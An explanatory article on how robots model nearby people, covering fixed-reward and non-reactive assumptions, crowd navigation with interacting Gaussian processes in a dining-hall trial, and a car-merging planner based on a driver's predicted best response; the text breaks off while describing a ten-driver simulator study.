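# Fixed-reward models of humans in robotics, and what happens when people react to the robot

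## How robots model people, and the two assumptions in question

A human model is the part of a robot's software that predicts what nearby people will do. Delivery carts, workshop robot arms and driverless cars all need one, because a good next move depends on where people will be a moment later. Most human models treat a person as pursuing a goal more or less efficiently, and many make two simplifying assumptions. The fixed-reward assumption is that what the person wants stays the same during an interaction and from one interaction to the next. The other assumption is that the person doesn't react to the robot, so a non-reactive human model predicts the person's behaviour as if it did not depend on what the robot does. The two assumptions often occur together, but a model can make either one alone, and they fail in different situations.

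### Rewards, policies and imperfect choices

A woman walks home from work every evening. The main street takes ten minutes, and a quieter path through the park takes twelve. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action, representing how much an agent wants it. Hers subtracts one point per minute of walking and three points for the noise of the street. The street totals −13 and the park −12, so she prefers the park. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. Hers is to turn in at the park gate, or carry on along the street if the gate is locked. Planning is calculating the policy from the reward function, by adding up the rewards along each possible course of action and picking the one with the highest total.

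Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses this calculation, inferring a reward function from observed behaviour by assuming the behaviour is close to optimal. An observer who sees the woman choose the park can infer that quiet is worth more than two minutes to her. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) traces the idea to Kalman's 1964 work on control theory; Ng and Russell later brought it into AI.

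People make mistakes, though, and some evenings she takes the street for no good reason. The usual way to allow for this in robotics is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, which Bobu and Scobee (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace to econometrics. It makes the probability of a behaviour proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(behaviour) ∝ exp(β × reward)

The number β is the rationality coefficient. With β = 1, a one-point advantage gives the park a probability of 73%. With β = 0 she is equally likely to take either route, and as β grows, the probability that she takes the better one approaches 100%. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the exponential form by assuming that a person settles for "good enough", meaning an average reward within some margin of the best. Of all the probability distributions that fit this description, the exponential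 one has the highest entropy, so it adds no further assumption about how she chooses. A wider margin means a lower β.

To infer a reward function with this model, the observer gives each candidate a starting probability, multiplies it by the probability of the observed behaviour under that candidate, and rescales the results so they sum to one.

The model has a known weakness that involves neither of the two assumptions. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues had people stack cups with a robot arm. A stable tower always earned 20 points, while an unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Most participants built the stable tower. No value of β can reproduce that, because with two options the formula never gives the one with the lower average a probability above 50%.

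### Interaction as a game

IRL in its standard form watches people who act alone. Now put a delivery robot on the park path. The woman's best move depends on the robot's, and the robot's depends on hers. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, writes this down as a game for two players. In slightly simplified notation, the game has a shared state x, which covers the surroundings, the robot and the person. At each step the robot takes an action r and the human an action h. Each player then collects a reward:

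robot's reward = R(x, r, h; φ)

human's reward = H(x, r, h; θ)

Each player's reward depends on both players' actions. The parameters φ and θ stand for what each player cares about, such as the woman's points per minute and per noisy street. Neither player necessarily knows the other's parameters. Each player tries to collect the largest total reward over the whole encounter.

An exact solution would be an equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. Dragan gives three reasons for not computing one. First, the calculation is intractable. Second, there are usually many equilibria. The woman and the robot can both keep left or both keep right, for example, and the robot cannot tell from the mathematics which she has in mind. Third, people do not make everyday decisions by solving games. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) add in *Mathematical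 Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* that most real problems have several equilibria even when the robot and human share a reward, so the shared reward alone does not determine which side they keep to.

Observing its partner can help a robot choose among equilibria. In *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* (Bansal, Xu and colleagues, 2020), a robot inferred which equilibrium its partner was playing during a pick-and-place task. It had fewer than half as many collisions as it did with the best alternative method, but the partner in that comparison was a simulated human with three possible styles of behaviour.

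A more common shortcut replaces the equilibrium with a best response, the action or policy that gives an agent the most reward, taking the other agent's behaviour as given. The robot's planner works out the person's best response to each of the robot's possible plans, then picks the plan that gives the robot the most reward given that response. The person in this model responds to the robot but doesn't try to influence it.

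A robot's uncertainty about a person's hidden parameters, θ, can be modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of step-by-step decisions in which part of the state is hidden and must be inferred. The optimal policy balances acting on the current estimate of θ with acting to improve that estimate. Dragan notes that such problems are intractable when states and actions are continuous, as they are for cars and robot arms. Nikolaidis and colleagues made one tractable by sorting people into a few types, so the robot only had to infer a person's type. In both cases, the robot's estimate of what a person wants can improve during the interaction, but the model assumes that θ itself stays fixed.

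### Two deletions

The human side of the game comes down to two rules. One says how the person acts:

P(h | x, r; θ)

A robot's model of a person can have two rules. The first gives the probability of each human action h, given the state x, the robot's action r and the person's parameters θ. The second describes how θ changes from one step to the next, possibly under the robot's influence. The fixed-reward assumption removes the second rule and makes θ constant. The non-reactive assumption places no restriction on θ but removes r from the first rule, which becomes P(h | x; θ).

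A model makes both assumptions when it uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to learn a reward from people acting alone, then uses that reward to predict how they will act beside a robot. Many models that look fully interactive still make one of them. In the two-player game of *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019), both rewards depend on both players' actions, but the human's parameters are constant. The same is true of standard assistance games, in which the human and robot share the human's reward and only the human knows it.

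The opposite combination is rarer. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) models a person whose parameters change as she gains experience with a robot arm, but who plans each move as though the arm would contribute nothing. The robot still affects her through the state, since she sees where the arm ended up. Nikolaidis and colleagues' model makes neither assumption. The person best-responds to the robot's last action, and her parameters shift at random with probabilities that depend on that action.

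### Three ways a person can change

Suppose the woman meets the delivery robot every evening. On the first evening it rolls towards her and she steps aside. This is an immediate response, and it doesn't affect how she acts later. After two weeks she has noticed that the robot always brakes, so she walks straight at it. She still wants to get home quickly, but she has a new strategy. This is human adaptation, a lasting change in how a person acts towards a robot, caused by experience with it. After a year, what she wants may also have changed. She may have grown fond of the robot and slow down to watch it, or dislike it enough to take the noisy street.

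A best-response model can describe a person's first evening with a robot but not her second week, because in the model the same robot action always draws the same human reaction. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, criticize game-based methods in general for this, and propose that a robot's action affects both the person's current response and her future strategy. People change over very different time scales. Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, mention fatigue between morning and evening, abilities that improve or decline over months, and operators who cut corners as a machine becomes familiar.

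An observer can find it very hard to tell a new strategy from a new reward. Suppose the woman's reward function has a penalty of 100 points for colliding with the robot and 2 points for stepping well clear of it. At first she thinks walking straight on has a 5% chance of a collision. The expected penalty is 5 points, so she steps clear. Later she lowers her estimate to 1%, the expected penalty drops to 1 point, and she walks on. Her reward function hasn't changed. But suppose the observer assumes she knew the true figure of 1% all along. At 1%, stepping clear makes sense only if the collision penalty is more than 200 points, and walking on makes sense only if it is less. The observer concludes that she now minds collisions less, when she has only corrected a belief about the robot.

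Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, showed that standard IRL makes this kind of error. It assumes that people's beliefs about how the world works are correct, and learns the wrong reward when they are not. Their method starts with tasks whose reward is already known, where odd behaviour points to mistaken beliefs. Once the software has estimated those beliefs, it can infer what the person wants in new tasks. One known task is usually not enough, because a belief that every action leads to the best outcome would explain any behaviour. In a study with 12 players of a spacecraft-landing game, the estimated beliefs explained the players' actions better than the game's real physics did. The method assumes that beliefs do not change, which is reasonable for a practised user but doubtful for a new one.

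The difference is often hard to see in the notation too. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), robot and human share one true table of payoffs, and the human starts with a faulty copy and corrects it round by round. Nikolaidis and colleagues summarise the same work by saying that the human's reward function changes to match the robot's, and the equations fit both descriptions. In the model of Tian and colleagues, θ can hold preferences, a goal or beliefs about physics. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) includes preferences, beliefs and emotions in the θ of its dynamic-reward MDPs, which are decision models where a machine's actions can change the human's reward parameters.

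This may not matter much for prediction alone, but it matters once a machine has to serve the person. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that a system can handle changed beliefs by aiming at what the person would want if she were better informed, but that this approach gives no guidance when her informed preferences change.

### Why engineers keep the assumptions

If θ is constant, every observation is evidence about the same quantity. If θ can change, each action may come from a different θ, and Tian and colleagues found that exact inference would then require solving a new reinforcement learning problem at every time step. They used linear physics and quadratic rewards instead. The assumption that θ is constant is also close to true in many applications. For example, few drivers change their preferences in the seconds that a merge takes.

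The non-reactive assumption also saves computation. Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), most of them at the driverless-car company Waymo, wrote in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* that "passive" prediction, which ignores the car's own future actions, is popular because it is tractable. Their alternative used one vehicle's future path as an input when predicting another's, and cut the average error by about 10%. Some of that gain may be mere correlation, because the input was the path the vehicle actually drove, which already reflected the other vehicle's behavior. Zhao, Huang and Song (2026), in *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction*, found that most prediction methods still leave out the robot's own motion.

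Some driving simulators also assume that other road users do not react to the car. *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark for driving software, assumes that the car and its surroundings do not influence each other for four seconds, so it does not have to generate new camera images when the car leaves the recorded route. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, trained a driving policy among vehicles that replay recorded paths. Their method requires replay because it trains the policy on its distance from what the recorded human driver did, and that driver is no longer a valid reference once the other cars react to something new. On one standard test, the finished policy scored 90.4 among replayed cars and 86.5 among reactive ones, while another policy trained only to imitate recordings fell from 90.4 to 83.3.

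So training without reactions need not ruin a driving policy, at least by this measure, but the measure is undemanding. The reactive cars follow a simple rule along the centre of their lane, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the simulator, leaves pedestrians and cyclists non-reactive because their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". A poor model of reactions can also be worse than none. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026), training among reactive vehicles improved results by more than 23% over the first second of driving, but training among replayed vehicles did better between four and six seconds. The paper suggests this is because the simulated vehicles drift or become passive over time, while recorded drivers stay assertive.

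Models also have little data from which to learn how people react to robots. In *PeRoI*, Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues (2025) counted 750 pedestrian tracks in the widely used ETH dataset, none with a robot present. JRDB, a dataset recorded from a robot, has 1,786 tracks, and the robot influenced the person in 28 of them. The researchers' own recordings, from a wide pathway and an open plaza, offer some support for the non-reactive assumption. Depending on the robot, 26% to 34% of people avoided it and 2% to 8% were drawn to it, while about two thirds walked on with no noticeable change.

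Much driving is similarly uneventful. On the raw recordings behind *NAVSIM*, a car that holds its speed and direction scores 79%, compared with 91% for human drivers. On scenes selected for difficulty, it scores 22%, partly because the selection removed the scenes it handled well.

How much the non-reactive assumption matters depends on the setting. Sagheb and colleagues find that a robot can influence a person only when the robot's performance depends on what the person does and the person is willing to change course in response. These conditions are seldom both met on an open plaza, but they nearly always are in a dense crowd. There, a robot whose model predicts that nobody will make room may find no safe path and stop, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

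## A robot crossing a crowded cafeteria

At lunchtime, people in a university dining hall cut across one another's paths between the pizza station, the buffet and the soda fountain. A robot crossing the same floor usually predicts where each person will walk, then plans a short path that stays clear of all the predictions. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, pointed out that this procedure fails once the surroundings are complex enough. The planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot freezes or takes a long detour. The cause is the non-reactive assumption. The fixed-reward assumption does little harm here, because a robot can freeze even if each person's goal stays the same throughout.

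### Why better prediction does not help

Many researchers blamed uncertainty. A common prediction method, the Kalman filter, can assume that a person continues at her current speed apart from small random changes. The further ahead the filter predicts, the more these changes add up, and the larger the area where she might be. A few seconds ahead, the areas for a dozen people can cover the whole floor. Some groups responded with more accurate models of individual walkers. Du Toit and Burdick instead kept the uncertainty at the level of the sensor's measurement error. This works in a sparse crowd, but Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that it cannot work in general.

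Suppose a robot knows every person's path exactly, and four people walk towards it side by side down a passage 3 metres wide. Each person is 50 centimetres across, so together they take up 2 metres. That leaves five gaps of 20 centimetres, counting the ones beside the walls, all too narrow for a robot 50 centimetres wide. If the two people on the left move left and the two on the right move right until the other gaps are 10 centimetres, the middle gap widens to 60 centimetres, and nobody has moved more than 20. People often make room for one another this way. The robot didn't account for this because the paths it knew exactly were only those people would take if it had no effect on them.

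Trautman's general argument has the same form. The planner looks for the robot path with the lowest cost, where the cost c adds up the length of the path and penalties for collisions:

lowest cost = minimum over robot paths of c(robot path, path 1, …, path n)

If the n human paths are fixed, each extra person only reduces the free floor space, so the robot's best available path gets worse as the crowd grows. Uncertainty makes the result worse on average, because a planner that must commit before it knows where people will go cannot do better than one that already knows. Perfect prediction is therefore the best case for this kind of planner, which still fails in a dense enough crowd.

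### Interacting Gaussian processes

One remedy is to predict people's paths given the robot's path, as a car can when it plans around another driver's best response. Trautman rejected this for crowds. If a planner predicts that everyone will give way to whatever path it picks, it in effect has full control of the crowd, and he thought such a robot would be "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous. His alternative, interacting Gaussian processes (IGP), treats the robot as a member of the crowd and predicts all the paths together.

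The method starts by giving each person and the robot a separate Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole curves. Each curve here is a trajectory, giving a position at every moment up to some time limit. A Gaussian process has a mean curve and a covariance function, which determines how closely the positions at any two times are related. Trautman chose a covariance function that gives higher probability to straight walking with mild bends, and fitted its settings to recorded trajectories. Each new observation of a person narrows her distribution. The method also treats her goal as an observation, an uncertain one, of where she will end up.

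So far nobody reacts to anybody. The next step is to penalise near-collisions. For every pair of agents, at every time step, IGP multiplies the probability by a factor that depends on the distance d between them:

1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here h sets the size of the safety margin and α the strength of the repulsion. Trautman set h to the closest distance at which he saw two pedestrians pass, and α between 0.9 and 0.99. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if two agents are in the same place, about 0.4 at a distance of h, and 0.99 at three times h. Multiplying everything together gives the joint distribution:

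P(all paths) ∝ P(robot's path) × P(path 1) × … × P(path n) × all the distance factors

No exact formula gives the most probable combination of paths, so the program draws samples. Each sample contains one path for every agent, taken from the separate distributions, and its weight is the product of the distance factors. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the best combination, then the program repeats the calculation with new observations, about ten times a second in the dining hall. In the passage with four people, samples where the robot drives straight ahead get almost no weight if the row stays put and far more if it opens up. A sideways drift of 20 centimetres is not unusual for a walker.

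A "multiple goal" version, mgIGP, allows for uncertainty about where people are going. Trautman divided the dining hall floor into a grid and found where people spent the most time, mostly at the food stations around the edge. He then estimated from recordings how often people went from one of these places to another and how long they took. A person in this model can want pizza first and a drink afterwards. The model has no explicit reward function, though goals play much the same role. It drops the assumption that people don't react to the robot, but nothing the robot does changes what they want.

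The distance factor is the least secure part of the method. Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, acknowledged that very little is known about what form it should take. They argued that free settings such as h build in an unjustified assumption about how much people will compromise, and replaced the factor with one that depends only on the agents' own distributions. In their version, the spread of a person's distribution measures her willingness to compromise. This is convenient but questionable, because a wide spread may mean that she would willingly step aside, or only that the model has little information about where she is going.

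### The dining hall trial

Trautman first tried IGP on video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. He gave the planner the start and destination of a real pedestrian who had walked through an oncoming crowd, and checked whether it would predict the opening the crowd had made for her. Over ten runs, its paths averaged 370 pixels in length, compared with 378 for the pedestrians and 403 for a planner that assumed no cooperation. But a recorded crowd can't respond to a robot, so he moved the tests to the dining hall at Caltech.

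The robot had to travel 6 metres across the busiest part of the floor. It was a wheeled base with a frame about the size of a human torso, a tablet computer for a face and a sun hat to shade it from the bright overhead lights. An earlier, smaller version had been practically invisible to people in a crowd. Its top speed was 0.3 metres per second, so a run took at least 20 seconds. Three stereo cameras in the ceiling tracked everyone, and the planner accounted for the five people most likely to collide with the robot. Signs at the entrances warned customers about it, but nobody told them how to behave. Testing took about three months and produced 488 runs.

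The non-cooperative planner used the same multiple-goal predictions as mgIGP, but it fixed each person on her most probable path and varied only the robot's. IGP allowed for cooperation but gave each person a single goal. The reactive planner, based on a widely used method called the dynamic window approach, drove the robot in a straight line and adjusted only its speed. Every tenth of a second, it picked the highest speed at which the chance of a collision in the next half second was below 30%. Six people also drove the robot by remote control for comparison.

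A run was unsafe if Trautman, who followed the robot, had to stop it because a collision looked imminent.

| Planner | Several goals per person? | People make room? | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative | Yes | No | 126 | 63% |
| IGP | No | Yes | 89 | 28% |
| mgIGP | Yes | Yes | 108 | 19% |
| Reactive | No | No | 80 | Not given |
| Human driver | – | – | 85 | 0% |

The non-cooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as mgIGP. It often found no path through the crowd and moved slowly along the edge of the area, where its steering was too imprecise to avoid the walls. IGP did much better even though its predictions of each person's destination were cruder, which suggests that allowing for cooperation mattered more than knowing people's goals.

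The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the non-cooperative planner was tested more often in dense crowds. It had 58 of its 126 runs in the four densest bands, against 21 of 108 for mgIGP. If mgIGP had faced the same mix of crowds and kept its unsafe rate in each band, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe. The non-cooperative planner's unsafe rate is therefore closer to two times mgIGP's than to three. Trautman was also judging his own method, and he knew which planner was running. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain the whole difference. At medium densities, roughly half a person per square metre, the non-cooperative planner was unsafe in 29 of 37 runs and mgIGP in 4 of 20.

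The thesis also reports that mgIGP performed comparably with human drivers at densities near 1 person per square metre, which is a shoulder-to-shoulder crowd. At most, this holds for travel time in the runs that the robot finished. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all the autonomous planners consistently failed, and mgIGP was unsafe in all five of its runs. The human drivers found such crowds extremely difficult, but nobody had to stop them. The journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), reports comparable performance only up to 0.8 people per square metre.

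The study timed only 40 of the non-cooperative planner's runs, so travel times are weak evidence of how well it performs. Those runs were reasonably quick, mostly because the crowd happened to leave an opening. For mgIGP and the human drivers, travel time rose roughly in line with density. The reactive planner's travel time rose faster, and it completed no run at an average density above 0.55 people per square metre. In denser crowds it barely moved until people had left.

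Part of the reactive robot's trouble may have been that it looked switched off, because it stood completely still when something blocked its way. With mgIGP, a blocked robot stopped moving forward but kept turning on the spot as the planner tried new directions. One customer noticed this and kept stepping round to stay in front of it, which the researchers came to call the "robot dance". A robot that is visibly looking for a way through may get more cooperation than one that stands still, regardless of how it models people.

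### When people do not make room

A robot that counts on people to make room is dangerous around someone who doesn't, perhaps because she hasn't seen it. Trautman argues that observations eventually outweigh the expectation of cooperation. As the robot gets closer and the person keeps coming, the most probable combination of paths becomes one where the robot goes around her. He saw this happen in the dining hall. But collecting the observations takes time, and his robot was slow enough to stop almost instantly.

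Recent simulations suggest that the danger is real at higher speeds. In *Learning When to Adapt*, Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026) tested BRNE, a newer cooperative planner that Trautman helped to develop, on a robot that could travel at 1 metre per second among 20 pedestrians in a 12-by-12-metre space. The robot collided in 2.4% of runs when the pedestrians avoided it, and in 76% when they avoided one another but ignored the robot. The second case is extreme, since these pedestrians would walk straight into the robot, but it shows how much the planner depended on pedestrians avoiding the robot.

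In the same simulations, a policy trained only among pedestrians who ignored the robot rarely collided in that kind of crowd (2.8% of runs) and never did when people cooperated. The simulated crowd had only 0.14 people per square metre, so there was nearly always a way round, which would explain why these results seem to contradict those from the dining hall. Assuming that people would not react did make the robot inefficient. Among cooperative pedestrians it travelled 16.2 metres on average, compared with 10.7 for a policy trained to expect cooperation.

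Simulated people can also be too accommodating. A random-sampling version of IGP that Trautman and Patel used for comparison had no collisions in one crowd simulator, but was unsafe in 17% of runs on the Zurich recordings. They found the same pattern for a planner trained by reinforcement learning, which its developers had reported as collision-free in simulation. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) recounts that in another widely used simulator, an agent that made no attempt to avoid anyone was safer than the agents that did, because everyone else got out of its way.

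Poddar and colleagues also question whether richer predictions are worth the trouble. They gave a robot balancing on a ball two ways of predicting people's movements. One was a neural network called S-GAN, which predicts the movements of everyone in a group jointly, including the robot. The other assumed each person would keep walking at her current speed and direction. The robot then crossed a 3.6 by 4.5 metre room in three conditions: three people walked naturally between the corners, one person walked straight ahead without regard for collisions, or one person set off and suddenly turned back.

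With 20 sampled predictions, the network was more accurate than constant velocity in all three conditions. Its average error among the people walking naturally was 26 centimetres, compared with 39 for constant velocity. With a single prediction, it was less accurate than constant velocity for the person who walked straight ahead and for the one who turned back. Using the network made no distinguishable difference in any condition to how quickly the robot arrived or how close it came to anyone.

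This counts against using complicated models in ordinary conditions. The robot replans many times a second, so a crude prediction doesn't have to be right for long. But the room never held more than about 0.2 people per square metre, well below the density of about 0.3 at which the non-cooperative planner in the dining hall became unsafe more than half the time. S-GAN's training data also showed only people interacting with other people, not with robots.

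### Pedestrian data without robots

The Zurich video is part of the ETH dataset, which contains no robots. Two other standard datasets, UCY and Stanford Drone, don't either, according to Agrawal and colleagues. A model trained on these datasets can learn how people make room for one another, but using it to guide a robot means assuming that people would do the same for a machine. Poddar and colleagues add that the people in ETH and UCY are mostly cooperative and know where they are going, so the data contain few of the awkward encounters a robot needs to handle.

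Even Agrawal and colleagues' own dataset was mostly recorded without a robot. Of its 18,669 trajectories, 15,461 were recorded with no robot present, 2,948 with a stationary robot, and only 260 with a moving one. The moving robot was always the same type of four-legged robot, and an operator steered it along a set route.

The few people who were drawn to the robot are a small exception to the idea that it does not change people's goals. Agrawal and colleagues represent the attraction as a temporary change of goal, in which the person heads for the robot and then resumes her original route. Whether her reward function has changed is debatable, because she may already have been curious about robots but had none to look at.

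The lack of data affects safety guarantees too. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety margin to a rule that limits how a robot may approach a person. Whether an action obeys the rule depends on what the person does next, which the robot can only predict. Conformal risk control is a statistical method for choosing the margin from past prediction errors. The researchers simulated many encounters, measured the resulting errors in the rule's value, and chose the smallest margin that kept the average excess error below a set level. A neural network then learned to pick a margin for each situation, so that the robot would be more careful when people were harder to predict.

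In simulated crowds, a robot that ignored prediction error collided in 38.8% of runs. A single fixed margin cut collisions to 10.2% of runs, but the robot reached its goal in only 31.6%, which is close to freezing again. With the adjustable margin, it collided in 3.0% of runs and reached its goal in 84.8%. It still broke the 1-metre distance rule in 53% of runs, and Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that it missed the 99% safety level they had specified.

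They trained their model of human behaviour on the ETH recordings, with no robot actions in the data, and they warn that the method will perform worse if people behave differently from the data. A robot is likely to make people behave differently. So although the calculation accounts for prediction errors, it may reflect only the errors the model makes when no robot is present.

### Estimating who reacts

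A robot that keeps wider margins also treats every wrong prediction as a danger, but Santjoko and colleagues point out that some wrong predictions help the robot. If a person steps aside when the model expected her to walk on, the robot has more room. Their method, published in October 2026, therefore tries to estimate which pedestrians are reacting to the robot and adjusts the robot's driving to match.

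The researchers began with the cautious policy, a neural network trained among pedestrians who ignored the robot. They froze this network and trained a small set of corrections to it among pedestrians who cooperated. A number κ between 0 and 1 controls how much of the correction the robot applies. At 0 the robot drives cautiously, and at 1 it drives as though people will make room.

To set κ, a second network estimates the probability that each pedestrian is reacting to the robot, based on how she has been moving. The program then averages these probabilities, giving more weight to people who are close and ahead. The weights fall steadily to zero at 5 metres, and people farther away don't count. Suppose one person is 1 metre straight ahead and has a 10% chance of being reactive, and another is 4 metres straight ahead and has a 90% chance. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so κ = 0.8 × 0.1 +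 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. A plain average would be 0.5, and the robot would rely too much on the cooperation of the person 4 metres away.

In simulation, the network classified pedestrians correctly 85% of the time, compared with 72% for an earlier method that also required each person's destination. In Agrawal and colleagues' recordings of people near a moving robot, Santjoko and colleagues labeled people who avoided the robot as reactive and people who walked on as non-reactive. The network's accuracy averaged over these two groups was 73%, where guessing would give 50%. The labels are only approximate, because someone who walks on may have seen the robot and decided there was enough room.

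Across five kinds of simulated crowd, the adaptive robot's paths were 16.7% shorter than the cautious policy's, but it had collisions in an average of 4.0% of runs, compared with 1.6%. It reached its goal in 96% of runs, compared with 98% for the cautious policy. A simpler alternative, a single policy trained on all five kinds of crowd, had collisions in 3.3% of runs. It took longer paths than the adaptive robot, but may be the better choice for a robot moving among people.

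The adaptive policy has a much clearer advantage over a policy trained only on cooperative crowds. Among pedestrians who ignored the robot, the adaptive policy succeeded in 96% of runs and the other in 60%. In 30 trials per policy on a real wheeled robot with virtual pedestrians, the adaptive policy succeeded every time and the other 23 times. But the researchers told the robot which pedestrians would react. They have not yet tested the full system, in which the robot estimates this itself, on a real robot among people.

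In one of the simulated crowds, each pedestrian had a 5% chance at every time step of switching between reacting to the robot and ignoring it, and the network's accuracy fell to 77%. These switches were random, but real switches may have a cause. Regulars in a dining hall who learn that the robot always stops have less reason to make room for it, and pedestrians may learn the same about robotaxis. A network that takes recent movements as input could detect that such a person isn't yielding, but it could not predict that a more cautious robot would lead more people to stop yielding.

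## A car merging in front of a human driver

An autonomous car needs to move into the left lane, where a woman is driving a little behind it. If its software predicts that she will hold her speed whatever the car does, the gap in front of her looks too small, so the car waits for her to pass. In steady traffic, it then waits for the next driver too. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argued that such planning makes cars defensive and hard for other drivers to understand.

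A human in the robot car's position would often edge over and expect the other driver to slow down. Sadigh and colleagues built a planner that can do the same, using the best-response shortcut that Trautman rejected for crowds. The shortcut is easier to defend with a single driver, since most drivers brake for a car moving in front of them. The planner drops the non-reactive assumption but keeps the fixed-reward assumption.

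### Learning the driver's reward

The first stage takes place before the car meets anyone. In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), the dissertation that sets out the method in full, Sadigh recorded one person driving in a simulator among several automated cars. She assumed this driver cared about five things: staying away from the edges of the road, keeping to the middle of a lane, driving close to the speed limit, keeping the car pointed along the road, and not hitting other cars. The penalty for being close to another car covers an area longer than it is wide, so being just behind a car is penalized more than being the same distance to one side.

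The driver's reward is a weighted sum of the five features. IRL finds the weights that make the recorded driving most probable under the noisily rational model. Because steering and acceleration can take any value, the method can't compare the recorded driving with every alternative, so it only requires that driving to be better than small variations on it.

The resulting weights are the θ of the two-player game. The planner uses the same θ for every driver the car meets and does not revise it while driving. This simplifies in two ways, by assuming that θ never changes, which is the fixed-reward assumption, and that all drivers have the same θ. The two assumptions are separate, because a model could give each driver a different θ and still treat each driver's reward as constant.

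### Planning with the driver's response

The planner treats the encounter as a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, in which one agent commits to a plan and the other best-responds to it. The car leads. Let r now stand for the car's whole plan over the next few moments and h for the driver's. The calculation has two layers:

h\*(r) = the h that maximizes H(x, r, h; θ)

r\* = the r that maximizes R(x, r, h\*(r); φ)

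The inner layer predicts what the driver will do if the car follows plan r. The outer layer searches for the plan that earns the car the most reward given that response. Like Trautman's robot, the car carries out only the first step of its plan and then recalculates, a method called model predictive control.

Sadigh describes the result as an underactuated system, a term for machines that can move in ways no motor controls directly, such as a crane with a swinging load. The car controls its own steering and pedals, but it can control the other vehicle only through the driver's response.

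The model also gives the driver information she cannot have. In Sadigh's first version, the driver guesses the rest of the car's plan from what it has done so far and responds to that guess. In the final version, she responds to the car's actual plan. Sadigh argues that the plan covers such a short time that a driver can extrapolate it well enough, but says the model would not work in adversarial situations, where the driver would try to influence the car in turn.

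A car that plans only a short way ahead may fail to merge. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) tested a short-horizon planner in simulation on a hard merge, in which the autonomous car starts behind the human driver. The car overtook her but never moved into her lane. When the researchers added a second planner that solved a game over a longer period, the car overtook her and merged in front of her.

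### The derivative of a response

To improve a plan, the program needs to know how the car's reward would change if it altered r slightly. There are two effects. The car's own movement changes the reward directly, and it also changes what the driver does, which changes the reward again:

dR/dr = ∂R/∂r + ∂R/∂h × dh\*/dr

The last factor is the hard one. It says how the driver's best response shifts when the car's plan shifts, but there is no formula for h\*(r), only a search that finds it for one r at a time. Sadigh gets round this with implicit differentiation. At the driver's best response, no small change in h can raise her reward, so the slope of H with respect to h is zero:

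∂H/∂h = 0 at h = h\*(r)

This holds for every r. If r changes a little, h\* must change by just enough to keep the slope at zero. Differentiating the equation with respect to r gives

∂²H/∂h² × dh\*/dr + ∂²H/∂h∂r = 0

and therefore

dh\*/dr = −(∂²H/∂h∂r) / (∂²H/∂h²)

A toy case shows that the formula works. Let h be the driver's speed and r the distance the car has pushed into her lane, both as plain numbers, and let her reward be

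H = −(h − 1)² − (h + r − 1)²

The first term is her preference for a speed of 1. The second makes her want to go slower the further the car pushes in. Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives −2(h − 1) − 2(h + r − 1) = 0, so her best response is h\* = 1 − r/2, and its derivative with respect to r is −1/2. The formula gives the same answer without solving for h. The second derivative with respect to h is −4 and the mixed derivative is −2, so dh\*/dr = −(−2)/(−4) = −1/2.

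Now suppose the car's reward is R = −h² − r², which increases as she slows down and decreases as the car pushes in. A planner that assumes she will drive at 1 regardless chooses r = 0, because pushing in would only lower the reward, and gets −1. For a planner that includes her response, the reward's slope at r = 0 is 0 + (−2)(−1/2) = 1, so pushing in a little raises the reward. The slope reaches zero at r = 0.4, where she drives at 0.8 and the car gets −0.8.

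In the real planner, r and h are lists of steering and acceleration values, the second derivatives are matrices, and division becomes multiplication by an inverse matrix. A standard search method then follows the slope uphill, fast enough to run close to real time. However, the search is local. If a driver could either brake or speed up to close the gap, she has two different good responses, and a derivative taken at one does not show that she might switch to the other.

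### Ten drivers in a simulator

Sadigh tested the planner with ten licensed drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a car they saw from above on a screen. In the control condition, the autonomous car's reward was similar to the learned human reward, so it tried to drive fast and avoid collisions. In the experimental condition, the reward had an extra term for something the person should do.

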